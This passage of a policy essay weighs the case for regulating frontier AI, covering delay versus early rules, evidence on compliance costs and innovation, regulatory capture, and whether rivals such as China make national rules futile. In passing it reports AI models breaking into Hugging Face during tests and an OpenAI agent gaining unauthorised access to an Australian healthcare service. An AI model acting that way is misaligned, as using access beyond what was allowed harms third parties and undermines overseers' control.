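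The delegated standards, which were meant to keep the law flexible, were the part that failed. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter for frontier developers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that these duties require providers of the most advanced models to address risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties are general, and companies can follow a code of practice instead of waiting for standards, which the Commission has not even requested for these models. This gives some support to starting with principles, but enforcement is only four months old, and following the code gives companies less legal certainty than an official standard would.

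The postponement applies to a different part of the Act from the frontier AI rules, so opponents are wrong to cite it as proof that Europe is retreating from those rules. It is much better evidence against laws that can't work until a committee has finished hundreds of pages of technical detail.

### What Amodei gained and lost by waiting

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons. But it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and feared that an early law would create pointless work while missing the worst dangers. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for this reason. In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws instead, hoping that disclosure would provide evidence for more precise rules later. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, and he now wants mandatory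 testing by qualified outsiders and government power to block or reverse a release.

Waiting gave Amodei a better target. Hacking was the danger that convinced many policymakers, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made it plain, whereas a detailed list of tests written in 2024 might have concentrated on biology. But SB 1047 required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid certain harms that killed many people or cost more than $500 million, rather than a detailed list of tests, and a duty like that doesn't depend on guessing which danger will come first. Amodei's reasoning supports waiting before prescribing particular tests, but it gives much less reason to delay a general duty.

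It is also doubtful that the transparency laws contributed much. California's did not take effect until January 2026, and Amodei's main example is a model from his own company, Anthropic, which would have tested it with or without the law. Disclosure may still produce the evidence he hoped for, but it doesn't seem to be what changed his mind.

The drawback was delay. Amodei himself worries that policymakers' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, no federal law required OpenAI to isolate or monitor its tests. Nobody can know whether an earlier law would have included such a duty or prevented the breach. Amodei proposes waiting again before going further. He says AI may soon need stricter controls, like those on nuclear materials, but that governments should not act prematurely.

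Suppose, to use invented numbers, that waiting a year would avoid 2 units of harm from a badly drafted rule, but would risk a harm of 50 units that the rule would have prevented. Waiting reduces expected harm only if the chance of the larger harm is below 4 per cent (2 divided by 50). It reduces expected harm by 1.5 units if that chance is 1 per cent, but increases it by 3 units if the chance is 10 per cent.

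If the early rule were so badly aimed that it would stop only a quarter of such harms, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 12.5p, and waiting would be the better choice if the chance of harm was below 16 per cent. So someone who expects a poor first draft has a real argument for delay. But the argument weakens with each further delay, because the first year of waiting usually yields the most information. If a second year would save only 0.5 units and a fully effective rule is available, waiting again makes sense only when p is below 1 per cent.

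A government can also pass a low-cost law while it waits. Suppose a disclosure law costs 0.2 units for the year and prevents a fifth of the expected harm, which is 10p. Its benefit exceeds its cost once p is above 2 per cent, and requiring disclosure now while postponing the full rule is better than passing the full rule at once as long as p is below 4.5 per cent. On these numbers, Anthropic's position in 2025 was right if the chance of a preventable disaster that year was between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and too cautious about regulating if it was higher.

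## Testing the claim that rules cost too much innovation

These calculations all depend on what a rule costs, which opponents say supporters underestimate. Engineers have less time to build products when they have to document tests. A developer waiting for approval earns nothing from a finished model. Founders and investors may move to countries with lighter rules. Much of the compliance work also costs about the same for companies of any size, so a duty that a large company can easily afford can put a start-up out of business. *The Right and Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Lomasky, 2024) predicts that strict rules will make some companies relocate or fail, and that smaller ones will withdraw their services because they can't afford a different version for each set of rules.

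The products a rule prevents can matter more than the money firms spend on compliance, because nobody knows in advance which new products will succeed. A rule that stops only products that would have failed anyway does little harm. But if success is unpredictable, halving the number of attempts also roughly halves the number of successes, and the public never learns which products it missed.

### Evidence that rules reduce innovation

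The most carefully designed study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses a threshold in French labour law to compare companies within one country, since whole countries differ in too many other ways. A company in France takes on many new duties once it employs 50 people. Among other things, it must have a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll, a health and safety committee and a union representative.

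The three economists found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Those companies might differ from others in other ways, so they also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets for reasons outside its control. Growing demand generally led companies to innovate more, but those just under the threshold responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to these data, that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. However, only incremental patents declined. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for an advance large enough to make crossing worthwhile. This offers limited reassurance about lost breakthroughs, because they also cite a comparison of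 multinational companies' subsidiaries in which job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018, is a closer comparison to AI. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that soon reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that developers could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 per cent of the value they get from apps.

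But Google was clearing out its store at the same time. In December 2017, it announced that it would remove apps that did not meet a minimum technical standard, its first clear-out on that scale in ten years, according to a response published by the University of Oxford (2022). The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had been shrinking almost as fast beforehand.

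So the one-third figure is unreliable, although some of the damage was real. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the true shares may be higher. But some of the lost apps presumably used data in ways the law was meant to stop, so their disappearance was not purely a loss.

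Venture deals also declined after the GDPR. The monthly number in EU companies fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, and by about 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so uncertainty about how to comply may have caused part of it.

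*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later separated the investors by location. Deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent. Those led by EU investors fell by about 13 per cent, but the data were too noisy to distinguish this from no change. Americans also became more likely to join deals that Europeans led, which offset part of the decline.

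Using the United States as the comparison could exaggerate these effects. If an investor moves money from Berlin to Boston, European investment falls and American investment rises, so the gap between them grows by twice the amount moved. But the earlier study found similar results when it compared the EU with countries other than the United States, so this can't explain the whole decline.

### Evidence that the cost is small

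In 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the EU that its regulations had left it "late to the race" in AI (The Regulatory Review, *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, 2025). Europe is behind. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, notes that European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73 per cent for American ones. But she mainly blames Europe's fragmented market, underdeveloped capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and immigration policies that do little to attract foreign talent, rather than regulation.

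Jia and colleagues report that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States. As a rough check, if the GDPR had reduced European investment by 26.1 per cent throughout that period, Europe would have invested 0.27 per cent without it, closing only about a seventh of the gap. This assumption favours the objection, because the law took effect only in 2018. Bradford is therefore probably right that privacy law is not the main reason Europe lags. But a seventh of that gap would still be a serious loss, and comparing whole economies can't show that the effect is zero.

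Some economists go further and argue that rules can pay for themselves. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate in ways that recover some or all of the cost, for instance by wasting less material. The weak version of this Porter hypothesis says that regulation stimulates innovation, and the strong version adds that it raises productivity. The OECD describes the evidence as inconclusive.

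*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for companies or industries. This may be because a rule can close an inefficient plant, which hurts its owner, while production moves to more efficient ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation reliably and severely harms an industry, although an insignificant result does not prove that a rule costs nothing.

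Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies similar reasoning to AI and says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The example gives limited support for AI rules, because emissions rules let Tesla earn money by selling credits to carmakers that missed their targets. A law that requires every frontier developer to test its models would not pay any of them for making a safer one. Abiri also writes that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the GDPR studies found the reverse.

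Regulators can reduce the burden of a rule without abolishing it. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test new financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision. A case officer helps each company understand the rules. Because companies entered in successive groups, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) could compare those that had entered with those that would enter later. In the two years after entering, companies raised 15 per cent more capital, or about $700,000, than the later entrants. They were also more likely to stay in business: 75 per cent did, compared with 60 per cent of similar companies outside the sandbox.

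The FCA accepted only 118 of 375 applicants to its regulatory sandbox, so it may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found some support for this. Participants outperformed similar companies, but they did no better after the sandbox than before it. The matched samples included only 38 to 46 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate gain. It also found that after one start-up joined, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money, perhaps because they could copy arrangements the regulator had already accepted. If so, part of the burden of regulation is uncertainty about what the regulator will allow.

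### Predicted and actual costs

Supporters of regulation often say that compliance turns out cheaper than predicted. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) checked this in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* for 25 mainly American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. In the paper's published version, which covers 28 rules, they were too high for 14 and too low for 3.

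This looks like good news for regulators until one asks why the totals were lower. Often the rule had reduced pollution by less than officials expected, so companies spent less because they did less. The cost of each unit of reduction was about as likely to be underestimated as overestimated, except under rules that used economic incentives, where forecasts were consistently too high. <br>

*Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*, which makes 34 such comparisons, likewise finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. In the break-even test, c and r may therefore shrink together. In the earlier example, halving both the harm prevented and the cost would cut the rule's net benefit from 2 units to 1. The evidence is also limited. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* looked at studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection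 Agency and reports that only a few of the studies provide information about a rule's total cost.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR applies to a student with one app as well as to Google, and it restricts the data that many apps need to earn money from advertising. The California and New York laws reserve their main duties for large companies and do not restrict how those companies earn money. The GDPR's effect on small developers is therefore a poor guide to the effect of these laws, but a better guide to the effect of a rule that covered every company building on AI. The finding that uncertainty deters investors is still relevant, since a vague AI duty could also create uncertainty.

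Forecasts of the cost of AI safety could also be much further off than forecasts for environmental rules, whether too high or too low. Officials can measure sulphur dioxide, and suppliers can quote a price for the equipment that removes it, but nobody sells equipment that makes a model safe. Regulatory sandboxes have limits too, because they reduce the damage a financial product can do by restricting it to a few hundred customers, and an AI model can do damage without any customers, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did.

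Speed also matters more in AI because a rival may overtake a new model within the year, whereas a power station that opens a month late still runs for decades.

### Putting a price on AI rules

The best-known estimates for AI date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, warned that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent.

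Much of the dispute concerned an estimate, in a study for the Commission, that the extra cost would be about 17 per cent for a company that did none of the required work already. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study, objected that this was a maximum and that it applied only to high-risk systems, which they put at 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. If a tenth of AI investment went into high-risk systems, an extra 17 per cent on that tenth would add 1.7 per cent to the total.

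The think tank also warned that a small company with a turnover of €10 million could face a bill of €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. The €400,000 is close to the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system from nothing (€330,000) and running it for a year (€71,400). But the company would pay the set-up cost only once, so from the second year its bill would be about 7 per cent of a €1 million profit. The first year could still be very hard for a company without such a system.

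These figures predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they don't cover frontier developers. Epoch AI, a research group, projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a rough estimate of compliance costs, suppose a developer with a $1 billion training budget employs 25 people solely on compliance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, the wage bill would be $10 million. Another $10 million for auditors and computing time would bring the total to $20 million, or 2 per cent of the training budget.

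Delay could cost much more. If a model has 12 months to earn back its training cost before a better one replaces it, each month of delay wastes a twelfth of that cost, or $83 million. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller and larger developers.

| Training budget | Compliance bill of $20 million | One month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of the budget | 8.3% of the budget |
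| $1 billion | 2% | 8.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 8.3% |

On these assumptions, paperwork weighs most heavily on small developers, while delay costs every developer the same share. A disclosure law is therefore cheap for a frontier developer, and the cost of an approval law depends mainly on how long officials take, but also on how much delay the developer already accepts. For example, a developer that already submits to a month of voluntary federal vetting loses little if the law makes the same month compulsory. Besides the developer's loss, c includes the loss to people who would have used the model.

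Accidents also cause delay. If OpenAI's pause in September 2026 delayed a $1 billion model by 11 days, it cost about $30 million by the same calculation, more than the total cost of compliance. A rule on isolating models would pay for itself, much as Porter and van der Linde suggested, if each year it prevented one such pause that the company would not have prevented anyway.

### Regulatory capture

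When Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, he is referring to laws whose costs fall mainly on a company's rivals. A company can also capture regulation by winning over the people who enforce it.

Karpf sees both dangers at Anthropic. He writes that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that favours Anthropic, such as making its rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already does. He also doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic can stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. But he thinks such monitoring works in banking, because the government requires it and can impose large fines. His argument counts against voluntary monitoring and against letting companies write their own rules, but it supports binding rules that a public authority enforces.

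Rules can also burden open models more than closed ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, update its filters and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded. A law requiring such control after release would be easy for closed developers to follow and could make open release impossible. Closed developers would benefit, but that doesn't prove they wrote the law for that purpose, since the lack of control is also a real safety problem. A duty to test a model before release does not create the same imbalance.

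A company's motives can't be observed directly, but sincere support for regulation and regulatory capture should lead to different behaviour. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals would likely prefer paperwork to waiting periods, because delays cost it as large a share of its budget as they cost its rivals. It would likely oppose exemptions for small companies, support duties it already meets and resist new ones. It would also likely want federal law to stop states from going further, whereas a company that wanted strict rules would be content with a federal minimum.

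On some of these points, Anthropic's record fits sincere support better than self-interest. It backed California's disclosure law, which spares most start-ups, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, including Anthropic's own. In November 2026, two months after Karpf wrote that Amodei's commercial ambitions came first, Anthropic delayed its next model at its own expense. Self-interest could still explain part of this, since a company that expects to pass a safety test may welcome one that its rivals would fail. The evidence of sincerity would be stronger if Anthropic supported a costly duty that its competitors already meet and it does not.

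A company's motives for supporting a rule also don't show whether the rule is good. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted the business. Legislators can learn more than they would from supporters' motives by working out who would pay for a rule and whether it would reduce the harm.

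Start-ups below the $500 million revenue threshold are exempt from the main duties, so those duties can't keep them out of the market. But a company that has just crossed the threshold would spend 4 per cent of its revenue on the $20 million compliance bill, compared with 0.04 per cent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The French evidence is most relevant to companies near the threshold. A developer whose revenue doubles every year is unlikely to limit its growth to avoid such a bill, but a slower-growing one might, or might sell itself to a larger competitor.

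In France, the effect shows up as an unusually large number of companies with just under 50 employees. Researchers could look for a similar cluster just below $500 million, but there are only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so they would probably have to study individual decisions instead. Legislators could make the threshold less abrupt by requiring incident reports as soon as a company crosses it and audits a year or two later, but a company might then train a dangerous model before its first audit.

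## Testing the claim that rules are futile because others will build the technology anyway

The core of the futility objection is that a developer can comply fully with a rule, including audits and months of waiting, and still leave the public no safer if another developer releases the same capability. People who make this objection argue that researchers publish many of the methods, that companies in at least two countries want to build frontier AI, and that any company that holds back will lose its customers to one that doesn't. If they are right, a national rule would affect who builds a dangerous model, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone does.

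Some people who want strict limits on AI share this concern. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, warns that limits will fail unless they become a global agreement. If the United States adopts guardrails and other countries don't, he expects the effort to be "symbolic at best".

### Leakage

Someone who says that others will build the technology anyway may be making any of four claims:

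- Foreign rivals will not adopt the same rule.
- Developers will relocate to escape it.
- Open models and copied methods will put the capability beyond the reach of law.
- Nobody can check whether developers comply.

The first three can cause leakage, a term that climate economists use when one country restricts emissions and they reappear abroad. If L is the share of the prevented harm that reappears elsewhere, the break-even test becomes:

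(1 − L)rh > c

In the earlier example, the rule prevented 3 units of harm and cost 1, so it is worth having unless more than two-thirds of its effect leaks. An L above 1 would mean that the rule causes more harm outside than it prevents inside, which is the escalation objection rather than the futility objection.

Leakage occurs when customers, investors or attackers turn to a foreign rival such as Moonshot AI because the rule has made American models less useful, slower to arrive or harder to misuse. If Moonshot would have released the same model without the rule, that release is not harm the rule has moved abroad. Relocation is a more direct form of leakage. With open models, leakage is low on the day an American company withholds a dangerous capability and rises as people become able to download a substitute.

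A company that secretly breaks the rule at home lowers r, but it does not cause leakage, because the harm does not move abroad. Cheating matters more between countries, because if neither government can check what the other's companies do, neither has much reason to sign the treaty that would stop the leakage.

There is little evidence that AI companies relocate to escape regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which Abiri cites as an example of companies' resistance. Altman withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice. The Act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they trained it, so a company can escape only by giving up its European customers. Meta did this on a small scale in 2024, when it withheld some models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation.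 Europeans lost access to those models, but Meta's conduct elsewhere stayed the same. A rule that applied only to training inside a country's borders would be much easier to escape, because a company could train abroad and sell to the same customers.

### Sunstein's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that a rule can be worthwhile even if no other country adopts it. His first example is air pollution. Smoke from an American power station harms people nearby, and reducing it helps them whatever China does, so nobody would say that Americans should wait for a Chinese Clean Air Act before having their own.

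The same reasoning applies to existing law. AI companies can already be sued for libel, trespass and fraud, and it would be strange to suspend that liability until China imposed something similar. Sunstein then imagines a federal commission that goes somewhat beyond existing law, for instance to protect property or cybersecurity. The commission would aim to prevent domestic harm, so China's inaction would mostly be irrelevant.

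Greenhouse gases are a harder case because the damage is global. Sunstein thinks a country should probably still cut them on its own, since this also reduces ordinary air pollution, prevents some climate damage at home and may encourage other countries to act. He admits the last point needs more defence, because a government might instead hold back its own rule as a bargaining chip.

He also says the commission would have to address serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. For example, a rule against AI cyberattacks could do harm if it also stopped companies from improving AI's ability to defend against them.

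Sunstein's argument works well for rules on how companies run their own tests, since such rules would have protected Hugging Face without help from abroad. They could also protect people in other countries. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to Australia's state healthcare service, and calls this exporting the risks of AI.

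The comparison with air pollution is weaker for AI misuse. Smoke from a Chinese power station mostly harms people in China, but a criminal in Ohio can download a Chinese model and use it against a hospital in Ohio. The harm would be domestic, yet a rule on American developers would not prevent it. Sunstein's argument therefore holds only if both the cause of the harm and its victims are within the law's reach.

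Matt Reardon, a reader, raised another difficulty in a comment on Sunstein's essay. Many people in the debate think that AI may have a winner-take-all threshold, and that the race to reach it carries a small chance of a catastrophe for everyone. Reardon accepts that some rules are worth having regardless of competition. But he thinks the real dispute is about rules strict enough to make people feel secure against extinction, which would restrict the work the race depends on. Each cut in emissions also helps a little, whereas making one country's developers safe may achieve little if another country's developers cause the catastrophe.

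This is a good objection to using Sunstein's argument to defend a national cap on training, but it does not make such a cap useless. According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model at the frontier of general capability from 2023 to the end of 2025. If that pattern continues, a dangerous capability will probably appear first at a company that American law covers. A rule could then delay the capability, or at least let officials study it before anyone else has it. The benefit depends on how soon others catch up.

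### How soon others catch up

The most quoted figure in 2025 came from Stanford University's AI Index. According to Abiri, it showed the performance gap between American and Chinese models falling from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in the thirteen months to early 2025. In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, reported a record low of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent, again the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

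A gap that had already been 2 per cent can't reach a record low of 6 per cent a year later, so these figures must measure different things and can't be treated as one trend.

Even for a single pair of models, the gap depends heavily on the test. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On hacking challenges, DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.

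To combine such results, CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of solving a task is one half when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and it rises as ability increases. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

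CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI is part of the US government, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but its estimate deserves more trust because it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Some of the tests are also not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

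Other estimates are close to CAISI's. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, which he gave to Fox Business in June 2026, therefore looks about right.

Kimi K3 came out the following month and renewed the argument. By scaling01's (2026) count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and K3 did much worse than the best American models in the British and American governments' hacking test. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. So the American lead may not be shrinking steadily.

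For rules against misuse, the gap between countries matters less than the gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so open models don't seem to be catching up any faster. For hacking, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months.

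Suppose defenders need a year to fix the flaws that a new hacking ability exploits, and attackers with the ability would do the same amount of harm each month until then. If a rule keeps the ability from attackers for four months, until an open model has it, the rule prevents a third of the harm. If defenders need only four months to fix the flaws, the rule prevents all of it. But if the ability helps people make a weapon against which there is no defence, the harm could continue for decades, and a four-month delay would prevent very little of it. Whether a restriction is futile therefore depends on how long the harm would last as well as how quickly the technology spreads.

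Abiri instead argues that if rapid diffusion erases a technological lead within months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to protect it. This is a problem for opponents who say both that rivals will soon copy everything and that regulation would sacrifice a lasting advantage. They can still say that a lead of a few months is worth protecting, but then they need to explain why delaying dangerous capabilities by a few months isn't worthwhile.

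### How much the followers copy

Chinese developers may be close behind partly because they learn from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train domestic ones. The practice also helps China offset American restrictions on advanced chip sales.

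It is uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains. The document review shows that the practice is widespread, but it can't show how capable Chinese models would be without it.

If American companies manage to block most distillation and Chinese progress slows sharply, distillation probably explains much of that progress. If Chinese developers stay about eight months behind, their own work must explain more of it. Chip restrictions could also slow Chinese progress, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

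Copying matters for leakage because developers who depend on copying a leader slow down when the leader does. A 2023 article, reproduced in *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem*, compared Chinese developers to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. It relied partly on interviews with Chinese researchers who thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. That estimate is badly out of date, but the mechanism may still apply. To the extent that it does, a rule that delays American models also delays Chinese ones. A duty to detect and block mass copying of a model's outputs could even reduce the danger from developers whom American law doesn't cover.

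But more than one company could do the copying. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer stopped, another could take its place.

### Whether China regulates AI

China began regulating AI earlier than the United States, though many versions of the futility objection assume that Chinese developers face no rules. Carr lists 2022 rules on the algorithms that recommend online content and January 2023 rules on synthetic text, images and video. The Interim Measures of August 2023 required providers whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities.

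These rules can delay a product's release. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving official approval. The wait was about five and a half months, though it is often reported as six, and Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product. The delay probably also hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company, because ChatGPT was not available in China to take its customers.

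Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite needing this approval. That counts against the claim that any approval system makes a country lose the race. It is weaker evidence about a strict system, because China softened its requirements. Taipei Times (2024) reported that regulators withdrew some of the most daunting ones after the industry complained.

The rules also do less for safety than one might expect from how many there are. According to Taipei Times, part of the required testing checks whether a model's outputs agree with socialist values. A model could pass that part and still help a hacker. The Interim Measures do not cover research that a company keeps to itself, so they would not have required a Chinese developer to isolate a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. They don't restrict the armed forces either. Cronin (2023), in *United States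 and China are taking opposite approaches to AI*, noted that China regulated commercial AI but not military AI, while the United States did the reverse.

In September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which deals more directly with frontier safety. It covers loss of human control, highly autonomous systems and the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear technology, and proposes continual evaluations and ways to intervene in an emergency. Carr presents this as evidence that China already has much of what American reformers want. But she also quotes the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which in October 2025 described an earlier version as an attempt to advance frontier safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions". Unless China turns the framework's proposals into duties with penalties, it is closer to a voluntary commitment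 than to a binding rule.

Chinese officials have also rejected calls to slow down. After American AI leaders asked for a slower pace in September, China described the idea as an attempt to hold back competitors, while still calling for cooperation, according to 24 Канал's *Китай критикує заяви про необхідність жорсткого регулювання ШІ* (2026). The experts in that report thought an agreement almost impossible. China does want influence over other kinds of rules. In July, the American public radio station KEDM (2026) broadcast a report on China's efforts to lead the writing of international AI standards.

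Opponents of regulation can fairly say that China is unlikely to join a pause, but they would be wrong to say that it won't regulate AI at all. A common standard for testing models is more plausible than a common limit on training them, because each government could adopt the standard without falling behind in AI development.

### When countries have held back

Fauchet cites the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 as a reason to think global agreements can work. The example is weak because fear of retaliation may explain that restraint better than any treaty. Four attempts to limit a technology are more informative.

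The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States had banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978, without waiting for a treaty. The protocol limited trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 its richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and use of the listed chemicals fell by about 98 per cent. When emissions of one of them rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

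Nuclear test bans worked less completely. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has never taken effect because several countries have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test from 1999 to 2025.

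Most countries with relevant laws forbid doctors to create babies with gene edits that can be inherited. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a specific crime. Nobody has confirmed a similar birth since his experiment.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in its most important case. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The convention has no inspection system, and talks to create one collapsed in 2001.

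| Case | How well restraint held | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What could a violator gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Almost completely | Yes, from air samples | Little, once cheap substitutes existed |
| Nuclear test bans | Mostly, despite countries that stayed out | Yes, except for very small underground tests | Better weapons |
| Gene-edited babies | One confirmed breach | Often only after a birth | Fame, but little profit |
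| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union broke it for years | Rarely | A secret weapon |

Restraint held best where outsiders could detect a violation and the violator gained little from it. Four cases are too few to prove that this holds generally, and someone could choose others. But the pattern makes sense, because a country has less reason to cheat if it expects others to find out and can get most of the benefit legally.

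Frontier AI does badly on the second condition. A company or country that breaks a limit on training could gain billions in revenue or a military advantage, and there is no substitute for a more capable model as there was for ozone-damaging chemicals. How easily breaches can be detected depends on the rule. The largest training runs need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and chips that few companies can make, so a limit on them would resemble a nuclear test ban, with large breaches easier to detect than small ones. But training is becoming more efficient, so the size of a breach that could escape notice will keep growing.

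An inspector outside a data centre can't tell whether a company is training a model, serving customers or running an unsafe test. Compliance with an international duty to isolate tests would therefore be hard to verify, as it is with the Biological Weapons Convention, unless countries let inspectors inside.

Open models are an exception. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers and test its abilities directly because DeepSeek had published the weights. Anyone can check whether such a model lacks safeguards, but the developer can't recall it once the weights are public.

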